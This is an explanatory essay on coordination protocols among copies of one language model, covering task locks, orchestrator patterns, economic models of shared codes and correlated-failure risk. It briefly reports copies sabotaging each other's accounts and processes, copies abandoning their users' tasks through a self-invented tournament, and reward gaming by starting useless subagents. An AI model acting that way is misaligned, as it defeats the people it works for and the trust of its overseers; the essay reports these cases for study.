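# Shared coordination protocols for many copies of one AI model, and how they fail

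## What copies of one model share, and what a coordination protocol does

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model as their computers allow. So that a copy can do a job, engineers connect it to software called a harness, which provides instructions, a memory and tools such as a command line. The copy writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result as new text, and the cycle repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this combination of model and harness an LLM agent in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A worker, or instance, is one running copy with its own context, tools and task.

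Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now let one worker start others and hand them parts of a job. Often all the workers are copies of the same model. A coordination protocol is the set of rules they use to divide tasks, exchange messages, share files, check results and settle conflicts.

### What is the same in every copy, and what differs

Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. Operators also tend to give them the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any task) and run them in the same harness. Claude Code adds a project file of instructions that every session reads, according to Anthropic's training page *parallel sessions and subagents*. An error in that file would reach every worker. The copies also tend to depend on one provider, the company whose servers run the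 model.

Each worker has its own context, which is the text the model currently has in view: the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the results of its commands. Workers can also have different tasks and tools.

Two copies with identical input can also give different answers by chance, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software draws one at random. This adds less variety than one might expect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which thirty copies of one model started work on a game at the same moment, and eighteen of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. Random drawing does not prevent this, because if a model gives one name a probability of 60 percent, thirty separate draws will produce that name about eighteen times.

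### Thirty copies build one program

Early in 2026, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The copies wrote its 100,000 lines over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions. Their coordination protocol was minimal, which makes it easy to understand.

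Carlini let the workers divide the work themselves. They shared a repository under Git, a program that stores successive versions of files and combines changes from several people. To claim the job of handling if-statements, a worker wrote a small text file with that name into a folder called current_tasks and uploaded it. Programmers call this kind of file a lock. If two workers claim the same job at about the same time, Git accepts the first upload and rejects the second, because the slower worker's copy is now out of date. That worker fetches the new version, sees that the job is taken and picks another. Course slides from UT Austin show the cycle as Git commands: claim the task, do the work, merge, and release the claim.

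A person can also divide the work beforehand. Anthropic advises engineers to choose tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another in a single session.

Carlini gave the workers no way to send messages. Every session began in a fresh container (a sealed-off software environment) with an empty context, so a new worker had to learn the state of the project from the notes and progress files that earlier workers had left. In Codex, by contrast, the main agent starts each subagent with a message describing its job, according to Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* The subagent keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes.

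The workers' edits then have to be combined. In Carlini's set-up, each worker edited a private copy of the files. When it finished, it fetched the other workers' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its lock. If two workers had changed the same lines, the one that finished later had to reconcile the versions. Carlini found that these conflicts were frequent but that the model could generally resolve them. Codex subagents all edit one shared folder, so they have nothing to merge, but one can overwrite another's edits.

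A coordination protocol also determines who or what checks the results. Carlini relied mostly on automatic tests. Designing the tests and their feedback took most of the effort, since unsupervised workers will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it isn't the intended one. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a stricter pipeline to prevent this. A second worker can also check a piece of work, accepting it or returning it with comments. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, calls this arrangement generator-verifier and warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it gets.

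Locks keep workers from taking the same task, and merges reconcile their edits to the same lines of text, but neither helps when there is only one task. When Carlini's workers tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, each hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen workers got no further than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, handle a random majority of the kernel's files and the new compiler handle only the rest, so that different workers met different bugs.

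Coordination also requires deciding when to stop. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, breaks coordination into five decisions: when to start another worker, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to finish. Carlini's harness had no rule for finishing and ran in an endless loop.

### The main patterns

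Most protocols follow one of a few patterns, or mix them:

- With an orchestrator and subagents, one worker or program plans the job, hands out bounded pieces and assembles the results.
- In a peer team, long-lived workers take tasks from a common queue and carry each one through by themselves.
- Under shared state, workers read from and write to a common store, such as a database or a folder of files, and no one directs them.
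- On a message bus, workers publish events and subscribe to the topics they need, and a router delivers the matching messages.

Carlini's project combined the queue of a peer team with the common store of the shared-state pattern, and had no orchestrator. Anthropic recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator and subagents, because this pattern covers the widest range of problems with the least overhead. However, subagents can share what they learn only through the orchestrator, and details get lost on the way.

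### Written, trained and improvised protocols

Carlini's lock files are a protocol that a person wrote into a harness. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in August 2025, predicted that such hand-made arrangements would not last. Its example was Claude Research, an Anthropic product whose prompt fixed the subagents' roles and told the lead agent how many to start. One reason for the prediction was that users once had to ask models to think step by step, until training made the request unnecessary. Another was that AI companies keep adding computing power and could use some of it to let copies practise together. Epoch AI also argued that a worker with the task in front of it knows more about how to split it than an engineer who wrote the rules months earlier. It limited the forecast to the next year or two, and conceded that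 cost and tasks that do not split cleanly would hold multi-agent systems back.

The clearest case in its favour is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a model released in January 2026. Moonshot AI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well. The model learned to act as an orchestrator for up to 100 subagents, with no roles laid down in advance. The subagents were frozen, meaning that training changed only the orchestrator. The reward had three parts:

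reward = λ₁ × (credit for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Each extra reward term addresses a specific failure. Without the first, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot AI calls serial collapse. With the first alone, it could collect reward by starting many subagents that had nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards only finished subtasks. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, until only the result is rewarded. Moonshot AI also measured time by the slowest path. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three parallel subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 32 steps, and starting a fourth subagent helps only if it shortens the 30-step path.

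A later version directs up to 300 subagents, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has also trained an internal research model for collaboration among agents. Anderson cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that public information shows only that models are trained to work as subagents under an orchestrator, which is much less than training whole teams.

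So the forecast looks right about the direction, but it seems to have predicted too early that written rules would disappear. In the version of Codex that Lyu and colleagues studied in November 2026, a written rule still forbids subagents unless the user permits them in a sentence. Once the user does, the main agent decides how many to start, how to divide the work and how to combine the results. Whether a behavior comes from a written rule or from training affects how engineers can repair it. They can edit a rule in a harness and apply it to any model that runs there, whereas a trained habit is stored in the weights, stays with the model in any harness, and may take further training to remove.

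Workers also make up protocols when nobody has supplied one. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Copies of the older models mostly fought, locking each other's accounts and killing each other's processes, or never reached a settlement. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the copies invented a tournament in which the language that gave the fastest program would win and the losers would withdraw. The rule was workable, but it meant that two of the three copies abandoned what their users had asked for.

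### Words for shared failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole system. An orchestrator is one, and so is the router on a message bus. Anthropic recommends shared state to developers who want to avoid single points of failure, because if one worker stops, the others carry on. But all thirty workers still depend on the store, and a corrupted repository would halt them all.

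Common-mode failure happens when several supposedly separate components fail on the same input or from the same cause. If thirty workers each misread the same sentence of a specification, the program ends up with thirty errors even though no central part has broken. A monoculture is a population whose members run the same component and so share its weaknesses. It can go years without a failure before an input triggers one of those weaknesses.

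Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than independent errors would. If two workers each get one task in ten wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on about one task in a hundred, and comparing their answers catches most mistakes. If they always fail on the same tasks, both fail on one in ten, and the second worker is useless as a check.

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call the failure of identical agents "monoculture collapse". They imagine a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. They distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents persuade each other of an error. Both can produce a unanimous wrong answer. Monoculture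 collapse needs no contact between the agents, only a common shock, which is one event that strikes many workers at once. Conformity bias is a form of contagion, the passing of an error, instruction or behaviour from one worker to the next. Cutting the channels between agents would stop contagion but would not prevent monoculture collapse.

When the report came out the category was largely theoretical, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* later acknowledged.

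### Sharing the protocol and sharing the model

Thirty copies of one model under one set of rules share both a model and a protocol, but agents can share either one without the other. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as one orchestrator with subagents that may run on different models. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a working example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed subagents that ran on MiniMax-M2.5, a model that had struggled as orchestrator. Agents share a model but not a protocol when two companies rent the same model and organise their workers differently.

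| | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| **One protocol** | Thirty copies under one set of rules. Typical failure: identical choices, as when most copies pick the same name. | An orchestrator on one model, subagents on another. Typical failure: a defect in the rules stops every model alike, as when a worker crashes and its lock stays in place. |
| **Several protocols** | Separately organised teams that run the same model. Typical failure: a common blind spot, so that every team accepts the same wrong answer. | Teams with different rules and different models. Typical failure: a mismatch where they meet, as when one word means different things to sender and receiver. |

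Reid and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an imagined city in a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A common protocol with an agreed list of status terms would have prevented it. Such misunderstandings are one drawback of variety.

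The difference between the two columns is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Models from different companies often have similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar training methods, so a team that runs on several models can still be partly a monoculture.

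## Why one protocol for all copies is cheap, and what risk it adds

In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), the economist Kenneth Arrow examined the investment that a common way of working requires. He used "code" to mean the specialised language that members of an organisation learn so that they can inform each other quickly. A coordination protocol contains rules about who does what and a code in Arrow's sense, which consists of status terms, file names and message formats.

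Warglien's *Language and economic organization* traces Arrow's analysis to two assumptions, that people can handle only a limited amount of information and that learning a code is an irreversible investment. A clerk who spends a year learning one firm's categories can't recover that time by moving to another firm. The investment is worthwhile because a good code spares people from handling irrelevant detail. But information that fits none of the categories may never reach decision-makers. An organisation also tends to keep its first code after circumstances have changed, because everyone would have to learn the new one at about the same time to keep understanding each other.

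### A model of shared vocabulary

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2005), in *Codes in Organizations*, turned Arrow's idea into a small mathematical model. A salesman describes each client's problem to an engineer, who solves it. Both can learn only K words, fewer than there are kinds of problem, so some words must cover several kinds.

Formally, a code C is a partition of the possible events. It sorts them into K groups, with each event in exactly one group, and each group has a word. An engineer who hears word k still has to find out which of the n_k events in that group has happened. This costs d(n_k), which rises with n_k. If p_k is the probability that the salesman uses word k, the expected diagnosis cost is

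D(C) = Σ p_k d(n_k), summed over the K words.

The best code, the one with the lowest D(C), uses precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones. If a vague word covered a frequent event while a precise word covered a rare one, swapping the two events would lower D(C).

Take six kinds of trouble that workers on a software project might report, numbered 1 to 6. The workers have three words, and the diagnosis cost is simply the number of events that a word covers. On team A, events 1 and 2 each make up 40 percent of reports, and the other four make up 5 percent each. Team A does best with one word for event 1, one for event 2 and a vague word for the rest:

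D = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

On team B the frequent events are 5 and 6, at 40 percent each. Its best code has separate words for those two and also costs 1.6. But the teams can't pass reports to each other unless they use the same words, and any common code costs at least one of them some precision:

| Common code | Cost to team A | Cost to team B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} {2} {3, 4, 5, 6} | 1.60 | 3.70 | 2.65 |
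| {1} {2, 5} {3, 4, 6} | 1.75 | 2.45 | 2.10 |
| {1, 2} {3, 4} {5, 6} | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If both teams send the same number of reports, the last code is the best one for them to share. It raises the diagnosis cost by a quarter, from 1.6 to 2.0, so sharing it is worthwhile only if the teams gain more than that from working together.

In the model, a common code helps by letting an idle engineer take the other service's surplus client. Each engineer can serve one client per period, but each salesman may get none, one or two. Crémer and colleagues show that a common code becomes more attractive as these mismatches grow more frequent, as the two services' clients become more alike, and as diagnosis gets cheaper. In one of their numerical cases, a service gets no client a quarter of the time and two clients a quarter of the time, and an engineer without any description would spend one and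 a half times what the job earns. The common code is then better until the difference between the two client populations passes about 0.68, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum).

Dialects, in which teams share some words and keep others to themselves, are never the best choice in this model when one engineer has to understand two salesmen. Suppose one salesman uses three words for the six events and the other uses two different ones. The engineer has to learn all five. If both salesmen used the same five words, they could name four of the six events exactly without giving the engineer more to learn. The result depends on a hard limit to vocabulary. Crémer and colleagues concede that some dialect would be worthwhile if extra words merely took effort to learn. A language model already knows far more words than any salesman, so its case seems closer to this softer version, and it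 should lose less precision than people do by using a common code.

A shared written code can fail if people read it differently. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) describes how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994, killing everyone aboard. Both services worked under one detailed operations plan, which barred aircraft from the zone until fighters had checked it for enemy radar. The Air Force read "aircraft" as including helicopters, but the Army did not. Copies of one model are less likely to read a word differently, which is a reason to use them. But they are also more likely to share a wrong reading, and then no disagreement between them would reveal the mistake.

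### How an early choice lasts

In the 2005 draft, Crémer and colleagues also let two separate firms choose their codes one after the other. The first firm picks the code that suits it best among those the second will accept. In the six-event example, suppose team B would accept a cost of 2.45 for the sake of joint work, but not 3.70. If team A chose first, it would pick the code in the middle row of the table, which saves team A 0.25 per report compared with the even code and adds 0.45 to team B's cost.

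They see this pattern in the B-2 bomber, which four companies designed in the 1980s with a common engineering database. The other three adopted Northrop's system. Boeing was developing its own and had little enthusiasm for switching, so the Air Force paid for the training.

Switching costs can preserve the opposite arrangement, in which everyone keeps a private code. A firm that gives up its code bears the whole cost of the change but gets only part of the benefit, so it may refuse even when the two firms together would gain. This happens inside companies too. In 1994 Microsoft had eighteen personnel databases, and when headquarters introduced common categories, the manager for Germany at first refused to give up a system built around German business. A similar effort at Procter & Gamble failed because the chief executive wouldn't overrule a division manager.

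Most of these obstacles shrink when one company runs all the workers. It has no rival firm to bargain with, so it can choose the code that suits the average task. It can also replace the instructions of 100,000 workers in one night, which removes the problem of people switching at different times. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, argues that conventions last partly because shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. A new copy's only shared experience is what is in its weights and the files it reads.

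Those files and weights still make the protocol hard to replace. Progress notes, tests and tools from other companies may all depend on the old format, and developers can't simply edit a protocol trained into the weights, such as Moonshot AI's. Designers can only tune a protocol to the tasks they have seen, so an early protocol may suit the first customers better than later customers, even without any conflict of interest.

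### What copying changes

In a human organisation, every new employee has to learn the code. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that copying AI workers avoids this repeated training. A firm could train one AI worker to the level of its best engineer, then run as many copies as its computers allow. Because the training cost is spread over thousands of copies, the firm could afford to give them doctorate-level knowledge of every relevant field and teach them every system it uses. Patel argues that a firm could also copy whole teams once it knew that their members worked well together.

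This is a strong argument for spending heavily on coordination. The firm makes Arrow's irreversible investment once, for every copy. The saving is largest for a protocol in the weights. A written protocol saves less, because the operator pays for each copy to read it again in every session.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, put the economics of copying into a formula. Let T be the computing power spent on training a model and I the computing power spent on running it. They assume that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. They also assume that developers can trade one kind of computing for the other: if they divide T by some number x, they can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c. Together these give

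output = constant × I × T^c

Their earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a company that doubles the resources it uses for both training and running models gets four times the output. The trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, so the gains eventually stop.

The formula's first assumption, that output grows in proportion to the number of copies, leaves out coordination. Twice as many copies do twice as much work if they answer separate customers, but not if they all work on the same bug, as Carlini's did. A good protocol might bring a team on a joint project closer to proportional growth.

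Patel goes further and expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because future models would exchange their internal representations directly. Carlini's workers and Codex agents still rely on written text. Patel also expects no conflict between workers' aims and the firm's, but copies with different tasks came into conflict in Anthropic's translation experiment. The essay is speculative and contains no measurements. It concerns AI that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel gives the essay only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

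### From n squared to n

A common protocol also reduces the number of links engineers have to maintain. If every pair of n services needs a custom link, that number is n(n − 1)/2, which grows with n squared. With a common protocol, each service needs only one link, to the protocol, so 100 services need 100 links instead of 4,950.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) base a theory of the company on this saving. They expect cheap connections to break large firms into many small specialist agents joined by a thin shared protocol. Their "headless" firm has a personalised interface at the top, the protocol in the middle and a market of competing agents at the bottom.

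The saving depends on new versions of the protocol continuing to work with old services. If each update breaks half the links, engineers are back to constant repairs. Checking the work also has to stay cheap. For a task that involves k services, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

where b and d are constants. The first term covers checks that engineers can reuse from task to task, and the theory needs γ to be below 1, so that this term grows more slowly than k. The second covers results that have to agree with each other, and q is the share of services whose results do. If ten results must all agree, there are 45 pairs to compare, and with twenty there are 190. So the square that the protocol removed from the links can come back in the checking. Carlini met this kind of dependence late in the compiler project, when new features kept breaking old ones.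 Klein and Wieczorek accept that their model fails for tightly coupled work such as financial ledgers and safety-critical control.

The claim matters less for copies of one model than it first appears, because its n counts independent providers, each with its own interface. Thirty copies in the same harness share one interface from the start, so they never needed 435 custom links, one for each pair. The number of conversations can still grow with the square of the number of copies if every copy talks to every other.

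Klein and Wieczorek suggest recording how many hours engineers need to add one more provider, and checking whether that number rises with the number of providers already connected. This is a good test, but they leave it to future work. Their evidence is anecdotal, such as that connecting a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, often takes about the same small effort each time. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents.

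### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Large teams of agents have succeeded, at least in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check it.

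OpenAI split its agents into groups whose members could message each other. It gave some groups a version of the problem that asked for a proof and others a version that asked for a disproof, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. After nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems. So people made several of the largest coordination decisions. OpenAI's announcement leaves out how the 10,000 agents divided the work, whether any directed the others, what their messages looked like, and whether their rules were written or trained.

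According to published totals, the Navier–Stokes effort used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), or about 48,000 tokens per message. If the winning group of 10,000 agents had sent all of those messages, each agent would have sent roughly 270, or three an hour. The group contained almost 50 million pairs of agents, so messages to single recipients could have connected at most about 5 percent of them. Unless the agents broadcast to many others at once, most pairs never communicated directly.

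OpenAI gave no result for 1,000 agents, or for 10,000 that couldn't communicate, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the team's protocol contributed. The team's result does show that an organisation of this size can solve a very hard problem.

### The bargain in numbers

Let F be the fixed cost of designing and testing a protocol, N the number of workers who use it, and c the cost of running one worker. The cost per worker is then

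F/N + c

If F is $1 million, the protocol costs $10,000 per worker for 100 workers, but only $10 per worker for 100,000. The running cost per worker doesn't shrink this way. Patel writes that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost pennies, but *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, in Quanta Magazine, cites an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing for that project cost several million dollars, or up to several hundred dollars per agent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including both training and running models. Parts of F also recur, since a new model may need new testing.

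A high total running cost strengthens the case for investing in the protocol. Suppose the running cost per worker, c, is $500 and a better protocol would cut it by 1 percent. The improvement would save $500 across 100 workers, which wouldn't pay for an engineer's day, but $500,000 across 100,000 workers. Testing is also worth more when there are more workers, because fixing a defect in the protocol fixes it for all of them at once.

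Every defect that they miss stays in all of them. Suppose that a worker has a probability q of failing in a given year, and that a failure costs L. If the workers fail independently, the number of failures has a mean of Nq and a variance of Nq(1 − q). If they all depend on one component, either all of them fail, with probability q, or none does. The expected loss is NqL in both cases. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's loss typically lies from the average, is very different:

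- independent failures: L × √(N q (1 − q))
- one shared defect: N × L × √(q (1 − q))

The first grows with the square root of N and the second with N itself. For N = 100,000, q = 0.01 and L = $100, the figures are:

| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation | about $3,100 | about $995,000 |
| Most likely year | about 1,000 workers fail | no worker fails |
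| Chance of losing $10 million | practically zero | 1 percent |

Independent failures cost an operator about $100,000 every year, and the operator knows it. A shared defect, however, has a 90 percent chance of causing no loss in ten years, so the operator could easily conclude that the protocol has no defect.

Even partly shared failures can create much of the risk. If the failures of any two of N workers have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if failures were independent. With 100,000 workers and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from $3,100 to about $99,500.

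This matters when a company would find one $10 million loss harder to absorb than a hundred losses of $100,000. That happens when losses are convex, meaning that each further failure costs more than the one before. Spare capacity makes losses convex. If 1,000 workers out of 100,000 stop, the others can take over their tasks and customers may notice nothing, but if all of them stop, nobody can take over. Repair can also make losses convex. Suppose L is the cost of one day's outage, and healthy workers can repair a faulty one within the day. When every worker has the fault, the outage lasts until people or some other system find it. If that takes ten days, the loss is $100 million instead of $10 million, and the expected yearly loss rises from $100,000 to $1 million.

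Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management*, reached a similar conclusion about computer networks. When many machines run the same software, one vulnerability can bring down many of them at once, and repairs take longer. A firm that counts only the benefits of compatibility will therefore make its machines too uniform.

Copying can also speed up repair. The operator needs to diagnose a shared fault only once and can send the correction to every worker within minutes, whereas a thousand unrelated faults may each need their own diagnosis. A shared fault may even be less of a problem than many unrelated ones, provided that someone without the fault is available to find it and the damage in the meantime is reversible.

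Convexity also affects searches in which one success is enough, such as the search for a proof. If 10,000 workers try independent approaches, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If they all try the same approach, the team's chance is still one in a thousand, so OpenAI had good reason to ask its groups for different ideas.

The comparison so far has used the same q for both options, which ignores the benefit of a large testing budget for the shared protocol. Suppose testing reduces the yearly chance of a shared defect to 0.1 percent, while independent makeshift arrangements stay at 1 percent. The shared protocol's expected loss is then $10,000 a year, a tenth of the alternative's, but its standard deviation is still about $316,000, a hundred times the alternative's. An operator might try to reduce that deviation by having redundant workers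 vote or by splitting the budget over two protocols, but either measure would use up some of the savings from sharing one protocol.

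## How teams of language-model agents fail at working together

The calculations above treat a failure as a single event with probability q, but failures in working systems take many forms, and the coordination protocol causes only some of them. A model may be too weak to follow a sound protocol, and splitting some tasks among workers does more harm than good. An engineer can separate these causes by changing the protocol, the model or the task while keeping the other two fixed. If a new protocol removes a failure when the model and task stay the same, the old protocol was at least part of the cause.

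### Fourteen failure modes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a catalogue of failures that several later studies have reused. They ran seven open-source frameworks for teams of agents. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company by prompting each agent to act in a role such as chief executive, programmer or tester. Each run used one model for every role, so the agents in a team were copies with different instructions.

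Six experts read 150 traces (complete records of a run), averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure they found, without using a prepared list. Three annotators then labelled traces separately and refined the definitions of each kind of failure until their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model used the finished definitions to label all 1,642 traces in the collection. Its agreement with the experts' labels was 0.77 in a check.

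| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
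| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks. They ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still useful to know.

The group names can mislead readers about what causes the failures. The most common failure in the group for misalignment between agents is acting against one's own reasoning, which happens inside a single agent. A lone agent could also repeat steps, ignore a requirement or fail to notice that it has finished. These four modes make up 53 percent of all failures. Withholding information and ignoring another agent, the two modes that most resemble bad teamwork, make up less than 3 percent.

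A run can fail when agents don't share or request necessary information. In one trace, a supervisor agent kept trying to log in to a service through an agent that specialised in it. The specialist had the required username format but never passed it on, and the supervisor never requested it, so every login failed.

### Changing one cause at a time

Some of the best evidence about causes comes from 400 runs in which Cemri and colleagues combined two frameworks with two open-weight models, 100 runs for each pairing. The table shows how many runs had an agent that did not recognise the task was complete:

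| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatDev** | 94 | 97 |
| **MetaGPT** | 3 | 76 |

Switching frameworks almost eliminated the failure with Qwen, the stronger model, so the protocol was clearly the cause in that case. The same switch helped much less with CodeLlama. An engineer who had tested only CodeLlama might have blamed the model and missed the defect in ChatDev.

MetaGPT had the opposite problem. With Qwen, it stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with one for ChatDev, and its checks were missing or incomplete in 51 runs, compared with 16. The trade-off was similar with GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups of failures, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Each framework did well in the areas its designers had put effort into. MetaGPT relies on written operating procedures for each role, whereas ChatDev has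 separate phases for review and testing.

The number of failures also depends on the task. Teams using the same framework (AG2) and model (GPT-4o) had 2.2 recorded failures per run on school mathematics and 3.1 on olympiad problems.

Sometimes a team fails because the protocol doesn't suit the model. AgentVerse, another framework, begins by asking a model to list a set number of agents in a strict format. *MASLab* (2025) ran it on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and found that formatting mistakes caused more than half the failures on two of three test sets. A stronger model or a program that accepts looser formatting might prevent these failures.

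The easiest repair is to write better role descriptions, which Cemri and colleagues tested in ChatDev. The agent acting as product officer sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told reviewer agents to look for unusual cases. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 percent. They also tested a different structure, in which the agents kept revising the work until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it met every review, and the success rate reached 40.6 percent.

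These scores equal 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the scores were 89.6, 90.3 and 91.5 percent. In AG2, splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier gave a significant gain with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such fixes are not enough, and conjecture that better models won't be enough either without better organisation. The conclusion about fixes seems right for these systems, but testing the conjecture required newer models.

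Later work supports the catalogue's broad outline. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, and any 50 runs included examples of all its broader categories. But some failure modes depend on the system's design. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise as team failures when each agent keeps its own context. Those three modes made up a fifth of the failures in the original collection.

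How often a failure occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 percent of failed runs but also in 59 percent of successful ones. Incorrect checking appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and only 14 percent of successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a check that lets a wrong answer through counts as incorrect. All these counts depend on a language model as judge, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical records.

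### Teams against a single worker

A catalogue of failures can't show whether one agent would have done better alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single workers and in four kinds of team:

- Independent workers never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
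- Under an orchestrator, one agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- Debating peers exchange messages for several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents message each other.

This gave 260 configurations (one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks). Teams and single workers had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

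The results ranged from 80.8 percent better than a single worker to 70.0 percent worse. The best result came from financial analysis, where an orchestrator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. The worst came from PlanCraft, a benchmark about making objects in Minecraft, where independent workers lowered the average score from 0.568 to 0.170. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average effect was −0.3 percent.

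In the traces, a single worker made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks on the crafting grid. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and none had to wait for the others. The models and protocols were the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the tasks.

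| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single worker | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Debating peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, strongly affected these results. Divided evenly, it gives a single worker about 670 tokens per turn, but only 170 under an orchestrator and 110 in a hybrid team. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning. That holds for a small fixed budget, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had no such limit.

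### What "17.2 times" measures

The amplification figures are easy to misread, because Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification compares final results:

task-level amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single worker fails)

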